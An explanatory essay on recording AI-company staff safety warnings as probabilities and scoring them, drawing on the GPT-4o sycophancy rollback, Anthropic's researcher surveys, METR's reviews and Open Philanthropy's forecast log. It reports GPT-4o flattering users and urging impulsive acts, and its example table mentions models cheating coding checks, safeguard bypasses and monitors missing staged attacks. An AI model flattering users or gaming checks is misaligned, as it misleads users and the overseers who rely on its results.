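# Scoring staff safety predictions to decide whose warnings carry weight

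## Why an organization would score its staff's warnings

Organizations that build risky technology rely partly on their own staff to spot danger. A safety warning is a staff member's statement that a model, training choice or release is likely to cause a specific harm. A large company receives many such warnings, some of them contradictory, and would release nothing if it acted on them all. One proposal, which borrows its method from forecasting research, is to record the warnings as probabilities, check later what happened, and listen more closely to the people whose earlier probabilities proved accurate.

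Scoring staff predictions might have helped OpenAI in 2025. On April 25, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of what followed. The company trains the model partly by reinforcement learning, adjusting it to make highly rated responses more likely. For this update, it added ratings from users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Clicks can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive acts, behavior that OpenAI calls sycophancy.

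Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who had been given the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, experienced staff who spend a lot of time talking with each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, began rolling it back three days later, and conceded within the week that launching was "the wrong call".

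OpenAI's account doesn't mention any record of how often such testers had been right before. Without one, it is very hard to know how much weight to give a remark that a model feels off. Ignoring the testers was reasonable if they had felt the same about every earlier update and those updates had gone well, but reckless if they had spoken up only twice in three years and been right both times. OpenAI promised afterwards to value hands-on testing more and to block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. That may be the right policy, but a single bad launch is weak evidence for it, since people publicly examine the hunches that came before a scandal but forget those that came before an uneventful release.

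*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a dispute within OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem of controlling these models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe either, and pointed to a recent model whose training the company had delayed to improve security.

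Counting how many employees are worried will not settle a dispute like this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. That figure shows how far the worry has spread, but not how many independent observations lie behind it, since colleagues read the same test results and talk to one another. Seniority does not settle the dispute either. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, but employees at several companies told Mills that their executives, who are more senior still, had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

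### Seniority, expertise, argument and majority

Managers usually decide whom to listen to based on seniority, expertise, the quality of the argument, or the number of people who agree. Researchers have studied how each of these relates to accuracy, mostly outside AI.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran the most direct test of whether standing predicts accuracy, in *Expert Status and Performance*. They gathered 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and related fields into six workshops and asked them to rate how well they and each other would do on factual questions from their own field. The ratings closely followed years of experience. In two of the workshops, participants knew little about each other beyond a one-minute introduction, but they still agreed on who the experts were. Everyone then answered the questions in two rounds. Across the workshops and rounds, the correlation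 between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.22, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 would mean that higher standing always went with smaller errors. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant, but nine were negative, so well-regarded people may have a modest advantage that groups of 13 to 25 people, answering five to ten questions, were too small to reveal.

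In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants predicted which published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. An exploratory analysis similarly detected no link between their accuracy and their education, publications or experience. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim lay outside their field. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes the wider evidence on expertise as mixed, and Burgman and colleagues themselves note that experts generally beat lay people on facts within their own area and that weather forecasters improve with experience. But weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, while a safety researcher who warns about a training method may never find out.

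How useful a forecaster's reasoning seems to readers is a poor guide to whether a particular forecast is accurate. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a large forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for political and economic events and often wrote down their reasons. Other forecasters then rated how useful those reasons were, without seeing the probabilities. The ratings had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts (a correlation of 0.07). When the ratings were averaged over many forecasts by the same person, the correlation with accuracy was 0.40. Longer explanations got clearly higher ratings, although length had essentially nothing to do with accuracy. A company that judges warnings by their written arguments,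 ignoring who makes them, is therefore likely to favor staff who have time to write longer memos.

Following the majority is the strongest of the four alternatives to scoring, at least when people give estimates that can be averaged. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, the group's average after discussion did about as well as the best-regarded member, or better. Any scheme that singles out individuals is worthwhile only if it beats that average.

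Past accuracy is the obvious basis for deciding whose warnings should carry weight. Of the indicators Karvetski and colleagues compared, a forecaster's accuracy in one season best predicted their accuracy in the next, with a correlation of 0.70. The measure also rewarded answering more questions, so part of that correlation reflects steady participation. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) likewise found a lasting gap in accuracy between the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

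Past accuracy is less useful for judging a single warning. When Karvetski and colleagues used it to predict how good one particular forecast would be, the correlation fell to 0.13. Luck explains much of the drop. An event with a 10% chance still happens one time in ten, and a person who correctly said 10% then looks wrong. An organization can therefore use a good record to decide whom to trust across a year of questions, but can infer rather little from it about whether a particular warning is correct. The questions in the study were also about world politics, and skill at answering them may not carry over to predicting the behavior of an AI model.

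### Record, score, weight, decide

The proposal has four steps. First, the organization records each warning as a forecast, which gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Second, after that date, someone settles the forecast by establishing whether the event happened, and scores it by how well the probability matched the outcome. All of a person's settled forecasts, right and wrong, make up their track record. Third, the organization uses this record to set how much weight the person's next forecast receives. Finally, someone with the authority to delay a release decides whether to do so, taking the weighted forecasts into account along with other considerations.

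Under such a scheme, a GPT-4o tester who felt uneasy would have written something like "30% that we withdraw this update within two weeks because of how it talks to people". This is blunter than "it feels off", and it exposes the tester to being wrong. A manager could also compare it with the tester's last twenty predictions.

Official risk assessments often use words instead of probabilities that can be scored. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The section headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Such words can show whether an estimate rose or fell, but one reader may take "low" to mean 1%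 and another 15%. Without a number, no later event can show that the estimate was a bad one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, came closer to a forecast when he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at "greater than 10 percent", as Nolan reported. He named an event and a period, but his estimate could mean anything from 11% to certainty.

Understanding a track record requires three more ideas, which can all be explained with the example of one invented company. Suppose the company has shipped 40 updates and had to withdraw 2.

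The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen. Here it is 2 in 40, so someone who knows nothing else about update 41 should start with an estimate of about 5%.

A person is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, when they give events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Imagine that Ruth, a tester, gave each of the 40 launches a 5% chance of going wrong, and two did. Her calibration is perfect, but her predictions don't help decide which update to hold back, because she gave every launch the same probability.

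Ruth lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Her colleague Omar said 50% for four of the updates and 1% for the other 36. The company withdrew two updates, both among those four, so Omar has calibration as well as discrimination.

A third tester, Ines, said 90% for the same four updates as Omar and 40% for all the rest, so her estimates added up to about 18 withdrawals. Most managers would have stopped listening to her by the tenth launch and remembered her only as the person who always complains. They would have lost useful information, because she picked out the dangerous updates exactly as well as Omar did and her estimates only needed scaling down.

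### Why memory cannot replace the record

Hindsight bias is a well-established reason to doubt that even a good manager can keep an accurate record of staff predictions in memory. Once people know an outcome, they tend to see it as having been more likely than they thought beforehand, and the bias also affects their memories of their own predictions. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of asking people how many muscles humans use for talking. If someone guesses 30, learns that the answer is 72, and is later asked to recall the original guess, the number they remember tends to be closer to 72.

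Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, measured the effect on probability estimates. Their 90 participants read short scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as a hurricane that grows stronger or weaker after scientists treat it with a chemical. Before learning which outcome had occurred, participants gave it an average probability of 50%. The researchers then revealed the result and asked participants to estimate the probability again as if they did not know it. The average rose to 63%, even though the researchers had explained hindsight bias at the start.

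The distortion could be reduced. Participants who saw the result first and were then given the same scenario without it came back down to about 49%. Two weeks later, however, people's judgments followed whichever answer they had given last, biased or not. If the same holds in companies, it is risky to ask in a post-mortem who saw the trouble coming, because an engineer who tells the meeting "I always had doubts about this one" may go on believing it.

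Someone who sincerely says that nobody could have predicted a failure can still show hindsight bias by misremembering what they themselves predicted. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after they had happened than before, yet their recall of their own expectations shifted toward the outcome.

The GPT-4o case shows how hard it is to reconstruct a warning afterwards. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cited three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack messaging channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could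 be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. A dated record of who gave the warning, what harm they predicted and how probable they thought it was would have left much less to dispute.

### What AI companies do at present

No AI company appears to have said publicly that it scores its staff's safety forecasts and uses the scores to weight their warnings. Some may do so privately.

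Some of the tools for scoring staff predictions already exist. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) noted in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* that Google had started a new internal prediction market. In such a market, employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. In December 2025, Kubinec's *Prediction markets* cited a report by the technology publication The Information that both Google and Anthropic have built such markets with play money. Kubinec gives the example of employees betting on when a team will finish a project. This is a good subject for practice because the outcome becomes known in the normal course of work, but it is quite different from betting on whether the employer's next model will do harm.

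Companies also ask their staff to judge safety-relevant questions but, as far as is publicly known, don't score the answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to find that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. A survey like that could serve as the first of the four steps if its questions are specific enough for later events to prove the answers right or wrong.

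## Writing a warning down so that it can be settled

A worry becomes a forecast when people who disagree about it would still agree, on a set date, about whether it came true. Few worries meet that test when someone first voices them. To turn a worry into a forecast, the person has to supply an event, a measurable threshold, a date, the decision the forecast depends on, the name of whoever will settle it, a probability and reasons.

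### From a hunch to a forecast

Suppose Ines, the tester at the invented company whose estimates run too high, says that update 41 "feels off", much as OpenAI's testers did about GPT-4o. Her manager could ask what she would expect to see two weeks after launch if she is right, but not if she is wrong. She answers that the new version praises bad plans. People can check for that, so the event to predict is that the new version flatters users more than the old one does.

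The company still needs a way to measure "flatters more." After the launch, it could draw 400 prompts at random from users' conversations, at most one per user, and have both versions answer each prompt. Raters would then pick the more flattering answer in each pair without knowing which version wrote which, because a rater who has heard about the warning and recognizes the new version will probably find flattery in it. If the two versions are equally flattering, raters should pick the new one about half the time. Ines and her manager set the threshold at 60%.

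They also need enough pairs. If the two versions are equally flattering, the share of picks still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of pairs. With 400 pairs that is 2.5 percentage points, so a 60% share is four standard deviations above an even split and would almost never occur by chance. With 50 pairs it is 7 points, and chance alone would produce a share of at least 60% about one time in ten.

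Ines sets the deadline at 14 days after release. The company can still easily withdraw the update then, and the result will enter her track record within weeks. The short deadline leaves out harm that takes months to appear, so she would have to write a separate forecast for that.

Ines is predicting what will happen if the company releases update 41 as it stands. If engineers hold the update back or retrain it, her forecast is void, so a warning the company heeds may never count in its author's favor.

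Neither Ines nor the team launching the update should judge whether the forecast came true. Someone on the evaluation team who has not seen her probability could do it.

To find the probability, she should start with a base rate. If the company has kept its older versions, it can run the same comparison on past updates. Say that 3 of the last 20 crossed the 60% line. Ines then starts at 15% and moves up or down according to what she has seen in her own testing. She ends up at 45%. Her reasons need only a few sentences and have no effect on her score, but they let a colleague check whether engineers have since fixed the problem. The finished entry might read:

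> If the company releases update 41 to all users by June 12 without retraining it, blinded raters will pick the new version's answer as more flattering in at least 60% of 400 pairs, within 14 days of release. Dana from evaluations will settle the prediction. It is void if there is no such release, or if raters finish fewer than 300 pairs. On June 3, Ines gave it a 45% chance. She had written three business plans to be bad, and the new version praised all of them while the old one criticized all of them. If the new version criticizes the next five, she would lower her estimate to 15%.

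Turning a worry into a forecast loses some of the worry. Flattery may build up over a long conversation, which raters comparing single answers would miss, or Ines may be reacting to a fault that nobody has named yet. The log should therefore keep her original wording beside the forecast. She could also add a cruder forecast, that the company will withdraw the update. This would cover problems nobody thought to measure, but the result would also depend on how willing the company is to admit a mistake.

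Blinded ratings are expensive. At two minutes a pair, 400 pairs take more than 13 hours of raters' time, so a company could afford this for a few warnings per release. Most forecasts will have to rely on data that the company collects anyway, as most of these do:

| Worry as first voiced | Event to forecast | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "Training on user ratings will make it a yes-man." | If the next training run uses user ratings, the finished model gives in to users' wrong corrections at least 5 percentage points more often than the current model on the in-house test, by September 30. | The evaluation lead, from the first complete test run |
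| "It's learning to cheat on the new coding tasks." | In a random sample of 500 solutions from the first week of training on those tasks, reviewers mark at least 10 as passing the checks without doing the task. | Two engineers from another team, who must agree on each case |
| "Outsiders will get around the safeguards in no time." | Within the ten working days of the outside test, a tester finds one prompt format that gets answers to more than half of 50 forbidden questions. | The head of security, from the testers' written report |
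| "The monitor won't notice if an agent does something bad." | The monitor misses at least 5 of the 50 attacks that staff stage in the October exercise. | The organizer of the exercise |
| "We shouldn't let it change live systems." | If the model gets permission to change live systems, at least one serious incident in the next 90 days has an action by the model among its listed causes. | The chair of incident reviews, from the incident log |

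The incident question is the weakest of the five because its answer depends on how colleagues grade an incident and which causes they list, and they may know that their decisions will settle a forecast. The company should write down its definition of "serious" before anyone forecasts.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own researchers

The closest published example is Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. The company relied on it because most of its automated tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative. The crucial question was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. That wording includes both an event and a deadline, which most warnings do not.

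Five of the 16 respondents first gave an answer other than the lowest-risk one. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR found several faults with this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most serious was that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%, yet a 45% chance of automating a research job would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage. Free percentages would also be much better for building track records, because two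 people who tick the same box get the same score whatever happens.

The survey's framing leaned toward ruling the risk out. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, the safety level at issue, and began by telling respondents that their answers were one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead employees to understate what the model could do, but classed the problem as minor.

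Anthropic also followed up with only the more worried respondents. METR saw summaries of those exchanges and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. Following up with only this group would have biased the total even if the conversations were fair. Some of the other 11 employees may also have misread the question, perhaps imagining a harder threshold than the real one, and nobody asked them. A company that wants to clarify answers should follow up with everyone or a random selection, and keep both the first answer and the revised one.

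One of the five never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The survey alone would not have persuaded METR, which relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a risky field of science.

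Anthropic repeated the exercise for its next, more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026), published in April, reported that one of 18 participants thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others saw a 50% chance of having one after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall "with a clarifying dialogue", as they had before, but did not hold one this time. That made for a better record, because people's first answers stood.

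The three months that the Mythos Preview participants were asked about ended in July 2026. In their discussions of automated research, neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, nor its September card for Mythos 5.1 includes a replacement survey or a check of the old answers. In both, the company relied mostly on its daily use of the model, along with internal measures that it largely withheld.

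Anthropic's statement in June that even the newer Mythos 5 did not seem close to substituting for its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones", does not settle the four 50% forecasts as "no". The company was judging the model against a threshold in its safety policy that concerns its entire research staff, and a model could do a newcomer's job and still fall far short of that. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the four employees were right, and colleagues inside the company would have trouble too unless someone defined the entry-level job more closely. One version that could be settled is whether, by a stated date, blinded graders will rate the model's work at least as good as the median new hire's on eight of the ten tasks that new hires receive in their first month.

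Anthropic has since made part of the question easier to settle. In CoBench, its internal test, a model works from a past state of the company's code, logs and messages to diagnose problems that engineers had solved. Anthropic expects that any model able to fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Reaching that score would not prove that a model can do the job, but a lower score would be evidence that it can't. Staff could forecast whether the next model will reach 85%, and its score would settle the forecast without another survey.

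Other surveys ask employees how much AI speeds up their work. The Decoder reports that in March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, though the company thinks the real figure is somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such surveys are one of the best available ways to assess the speedup, but its author believes that well-informed employees who have thought about it in detail would put the acceleration of research labor closer to 1.5 times.

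One survey of this kind, which METR (2026) published in May, did include a dated forecast. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR can ask them again in March 2027, but that would compare one self-report with another. METR suspects the answers are too high, partly because its own staff, who know how much people have overestimated such gains in the past, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

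The word "speedup" sounds measurable but can leave a forecast open to dispute. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, contrasted this with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's expectation of a 1.15 to 1.3 times speedup for the year. An employee's output, a research team's labor and the pace of progress can speed up by different amounts. So although Greenblatt's estimate looks too low, settling a forecast like his requires knowing which of these the forecaster meant and over what period.

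### Open Philanthropy's record of its own forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, collected its staff's forecasts for years, settled hundreds of them and published the results. Its *Internal Forecasts* dates the practice to early 2016.

Staff who recommend a grant write a case for it on a form with an optional section for predictions. The form includes a suggestion to scan the written case "for expectations or worries you could make predictions about". One employee gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 1, 2018. Once the organization approves the grant, the predictions go into a database. The employee marks each one true or false when the grant comes up for renewal or, if it doesn't, after the prediction's date has passed. The database then charts the calibration of each person and team.

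By March 16, 2022, Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of the 1,345 that had come due, 743 had been settled and 602 had no recorded outcome, many of which were waiting for a renewal decision. Open Philanthropy warned that these 602 may differ systematically from the settled ones. This would be a bigger problem in a safety log, where people are likely to put off the awkward cases.

The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall. The clearest exception was events to which staff gave more than a 90% chance. Only slightly more than half of these happened, although there were just eight of them. Forecasts below 10% averaged 6%, and 12% of those events happened. When a reader argued that these small errors added up to overconfidence, a staff member fitted a line to the calibration data and found a slope between 0.77 and just under 1, where 1 would be perfect, which means the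 probabilities were generally a little too extreme.

Open Philanthropy's forecasts were much weaker on discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.217. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.250. Open Philanthropy's explanation is that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but need to research the particular case to discriminate well. Most of its forecasts took seconds or minutes. A safety tester who has spent a week with a model would start with more information, so the result may not apply to them.

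The log has two other limits that matter for safety warnings. The person who writes a forecast usually also settles it, and can resolve doubtful cases in their own favor without noticing. A staff member also told a reader that only 2% of the predictions were about bad events, so the log contains hardly any evidence of how well the organization's staff predict harm, which is the sole purpose of a log of warnings.

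### Keeping the log

A company should set the rules for its log before anyone enters a forecast, because people will dispute any rule made after the outcome is known. The simplest rule is that every entry has a time stamp and cannot be edited. Each entry should also identify the exact version of the model, since the company may change the model several times between a tester's warning and the launch.

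People should be free to change their forecasts, and each change should be a new entry. The company then has to decide which entry to score. Public forecasting sites often average a person's probabilities over the whole time a question is open, which rewards people for following the news. Open Philanthropy collects a single forecast and never revises it. For warnings, it is sensible to score the probability that stood when the company made its decision. If Ines says 45% before the launch and drops to 10% on day 12, after hearing about the early ratings, only her 45% could have informed the decision to launch.

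Forecasters should not see each other's numbers until they have entered their own, or the log will record one opinion many times. Afterwards they can compare and revise. How much managers should see is less clear. Whoever decides about a release needs the probabilities and the reasons but may not need the names, and employees who fear for their careers will enter a safe number, whatever they believe, if managers can see who entered it. The person who settles a question should see its text and the evidence but not the forecasts.

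Who writes the questions greatly affects what a forecasting record means. Employees who write their own can pick easy subjects. Someone who forecasts every week, at 99%, that the website will stay up will soon have an excellent record without having told the company anything useful. Selection may also be subtler. Open Philanthropy found that its staff's forecasts about the distant future were about as accurate as those about the near future, and it suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked hard. It points out that accuracy even improves with distance on PredictionBook, a site where users choose their own questions, but falls as expected in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament where the organizers set them.

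A reader of the Open Philanthropy post proposed that a colleague read each write-up and ask for predictions on the points that matter to the decision. The organization was already trying something similar but expected it to be hard to scale, because writing good questions requires a lot of background, the staff who have it are short of time, and most of the information is confidential. An AI company would face the same obstacles, though a safety team that already works with the unreleased model would have less to learn. The worried employee could describe the problem, a trained colleague could draft the question, and the employee could check that it still captures the worry.

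Another reader chose numerical thresholds by rolling a die. To forecast whether a grantee will have staff in at least a certain number of countries, for example, the forecaster rolls for the number within a reasonable range. This stops people from always setting the threshold where they are most unsure, which had made the reader's own forecasts cluster around 50%.

The best way to keep staff from choosing easy questions is to have everyone on a panel answer the same fixed set before each release. Ten standard questions about test results, complaints and incidents would let the company compare people directly, and the log would show who skipped which. A fixed set won't cover a new kind of danger, so staff also need to be able to enter their own forecasts. Those should reach the decision-maker like any other warning, but the company should be wary of comparing employees on questions they chose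 themselves.

Some outcomes will be disputed however carefully people write the questions. Suppose that in August 2026 an Anthropic employee had given a 60% chance that the company's models would cross its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research by mid-November. In its *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that a day later the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

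The employee could cite the filing to claim success, and a colleague could cite the model's own document to reject the claim. This dispute would not have arisen if the question had been whether Anthropic would state in any public document, by November 15, that it had met the threshold. If a question is still ambiguous, the person named to settle it should decide within a week and write down why. The forecaster can then appeal once, to a second person who doesn't know what probability anyone gave. If the settler and the second person can't agree on what the question meant, they should mark it void and leave its wording unchanged. The log should continue to show void and overdue questions, because an employee whose worst predictions often end up in those categories will otherwise look like a better forecaster than they are.

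## Scoring the forecasts

Once the outcome is known, the company can judge a forecast with a scoring rule, which measures how far the probability was from what happened. Counting how often each person was right works badly for probabilities. A tester who gave an update a 30% chance of failing wasn't simply wrong if it fails. And when few updates fail, a colleague who never expects a failure will be right nearly every time.

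### The Brier score

The most common rule is the Brier score, which Open Philanthropy used for its staff's forecasts. Write *q* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over *N* forecasts,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*q* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1.

Suppose a company's staff warned of ten events, and three of them happened. Ana had given those three a 60% chance and the other seven 20%. Ben had given all ten an 80% chance, and Cleo had given them all 5%. Ana's score is (3 × 0.4² + 7 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.076. Ben's is 0.46 and Cleo's is 0.27.

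Someone who said 30% each time, because about 30% of such events happen, would have scored 0.21. Ben and Cleo both did worse than this colleague, who had no opinion about any particular event. Ben was far too alarmed and Cleo far too relaxed. (The comparison is slightly harsh, since nobody knew in advance that the rate would be exactly 30%. A company would use the rate from earlier years.)

Squaring the gap may look arbitrary, but it gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose Ana believes that an event has probability *p*, and she writes down *q*. Her expected score is

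*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her forecast doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), and the other term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so she expects the best score if she states what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no answer has a better expected score than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this property critically important because it encourages honest and careful forecasting.

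Without the square, Ana would lose the incentive to report her true belief. If she believed 30% and the company scored her on the plain gap, her expected penalty would be 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7*q* = 0.3 + 0.4*q*, so her best answer would be 0%. Even specialists can overlook this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a public test of AI forecasters called ForecastBench, converts Brier scores to an easier-to-read 0-to-100 scale by taking a square root. A reader pointed out that for a single forecast this amounts to the plain gap. The institute agreed that its scale isn't covered by the rule that keeps a score proper, but explained why this doesn't affect its ranking.

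The algebra also assumes that Ana wants the best average score. If the company gives a bonus to whoever scores highest, she may have a better chance of winning it by gambling. She could, for example, assume that the next training run will go badly and answer every related question accordingly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

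### Calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty

Ben's and Cleo's scores don't show what each of them got wrong. To find out, the company can group a person's forecasts by the probability they stated. In group *k*, the person made *n*ₖ forecasts of *q*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of those events happened. Let *b* be the share of all the events that happened. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

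calibration error = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
discrimination = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *b*)²
uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*)

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.076 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.076 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Cleo | 0.06 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Uncertainty depends only on the events, so a manager should neither credit nor blame anyone for it. Because it varies from one set of events to another, a Brier score means little by itself. For example, Open Philanthropy's 0.217 would be better than the score from always forecasting the base rate if half of the events it forecast happened (0.25), but worse if only a quarter did (0.19).

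A manager can correct calibration error with arithmetic. Events that Ben rates at 80% happen 30% of the time, so the manager can read his 80% as 30%, or show Ben his record and let him adjust. But arithmetic can't add discrimination. Ben and Cleo each gave every event the same probability, so after correction their forecasts all equal the base rate.

Cleo's calibration error is smaller than Ana's. Ana was too cautious, since all of her 60% events happened and none of her 20% events did, although with only ten events that may be luck. A manager who looked only at calibration would rank Cleo above Ana, and the person repeating the base rate above both. Paleka and colleagues make the same point with a papal election among 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, while giving five front-runners, including the eventual pope, 10% each is more useful but worse calibrated.

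The split also matters for Ines, the tester who picked out the same four dangerous updates as Omar but stated probabilities that were far too high. Over the 40 launches, her Brier score is 0.185. Ruth, who said 5% every time and so picked out nothing, scores 0.048. A ranking on the Brier score alone would put Ruth well ahead, but Ines's discrimination is 0.0225, the same as Omar's, and Ruth's is zero. If the company scaled Ines's probabilities down properly, her Brier score would fall to about 0.025 and match Omar's.

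The discrimination term gives full credit to someone who gets everything backwards. If Ana had said 20% for the three events that happened and 60% for the rest, her discrimination term would still be 0.21, while her calibration error would rise to 0.44. The manager should therefore check that a person's higher probabilities went to the events that happened.

### Low probabilities and the log score

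The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is −ln(*q*) if the event happened and −ln(1 − *q*) if it didn't, averaged over the forecasts. Lower is again better, though some authors leave out the minus sign so that higher is better. The log score is also strictly proper and puts the four forecasters in the same order: Ana gets 0.31, the base rate 0.61, Cleo 0.93 and Ben 1.19.

The two rules differ most when someone gives a very low probability to an event that then happens:

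| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, a person who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score barely worse than one who said 1%, although the second person thought the event ten times as likely. The difference is also small over a long record. If 1,000 events each have a 1% chance and ten happen, someone who always says 0.1% gets a Brier score less than 1% worse than someone who correctly says 1% each time, but a log score 25% worse.

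The choice of scoring rule matters when a decision depends on how small a risk is. A company might accept a 1-in-1,000 chance that an update leaks users' private conversations, but not a 1-in-100 chance. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses log scores because they are more sensitive to probabilities below 10% and above 90%, where it expects many consequential events to fall. The choice matters much less for questions on which most people answer between 10% and 90%.

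The drawback of the log score is that one miss can dominate a forecaster's record, even if the mistake was made in settling the question. If Dana from evaluations settles 1% of questions wrongly, a tester who thinks an event has a 0.1% chance of happening should forecast about 1.1%, the chance that Dana will record it as having happened. Such errors are realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite an automated method of settling questions that was wrong 1% to 5% of the time.

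A company can sensibly use the Brier score for all its forecasts and add the logarithmic score for questions about unlikely harms, with 0.1% as the lowest probability people can give. This floor rules out answers of 0.01%, but no company will settle enough forecasts to tell 0.01% from 0.1%.

Under either rule, the company has to score every forecast, including those for events that didn't happen. Ben gave the three events that happened an 80% chance and Ana gave them 60%, so anyone who looks only at those disasters will conclude that Ben was the better forecaster.

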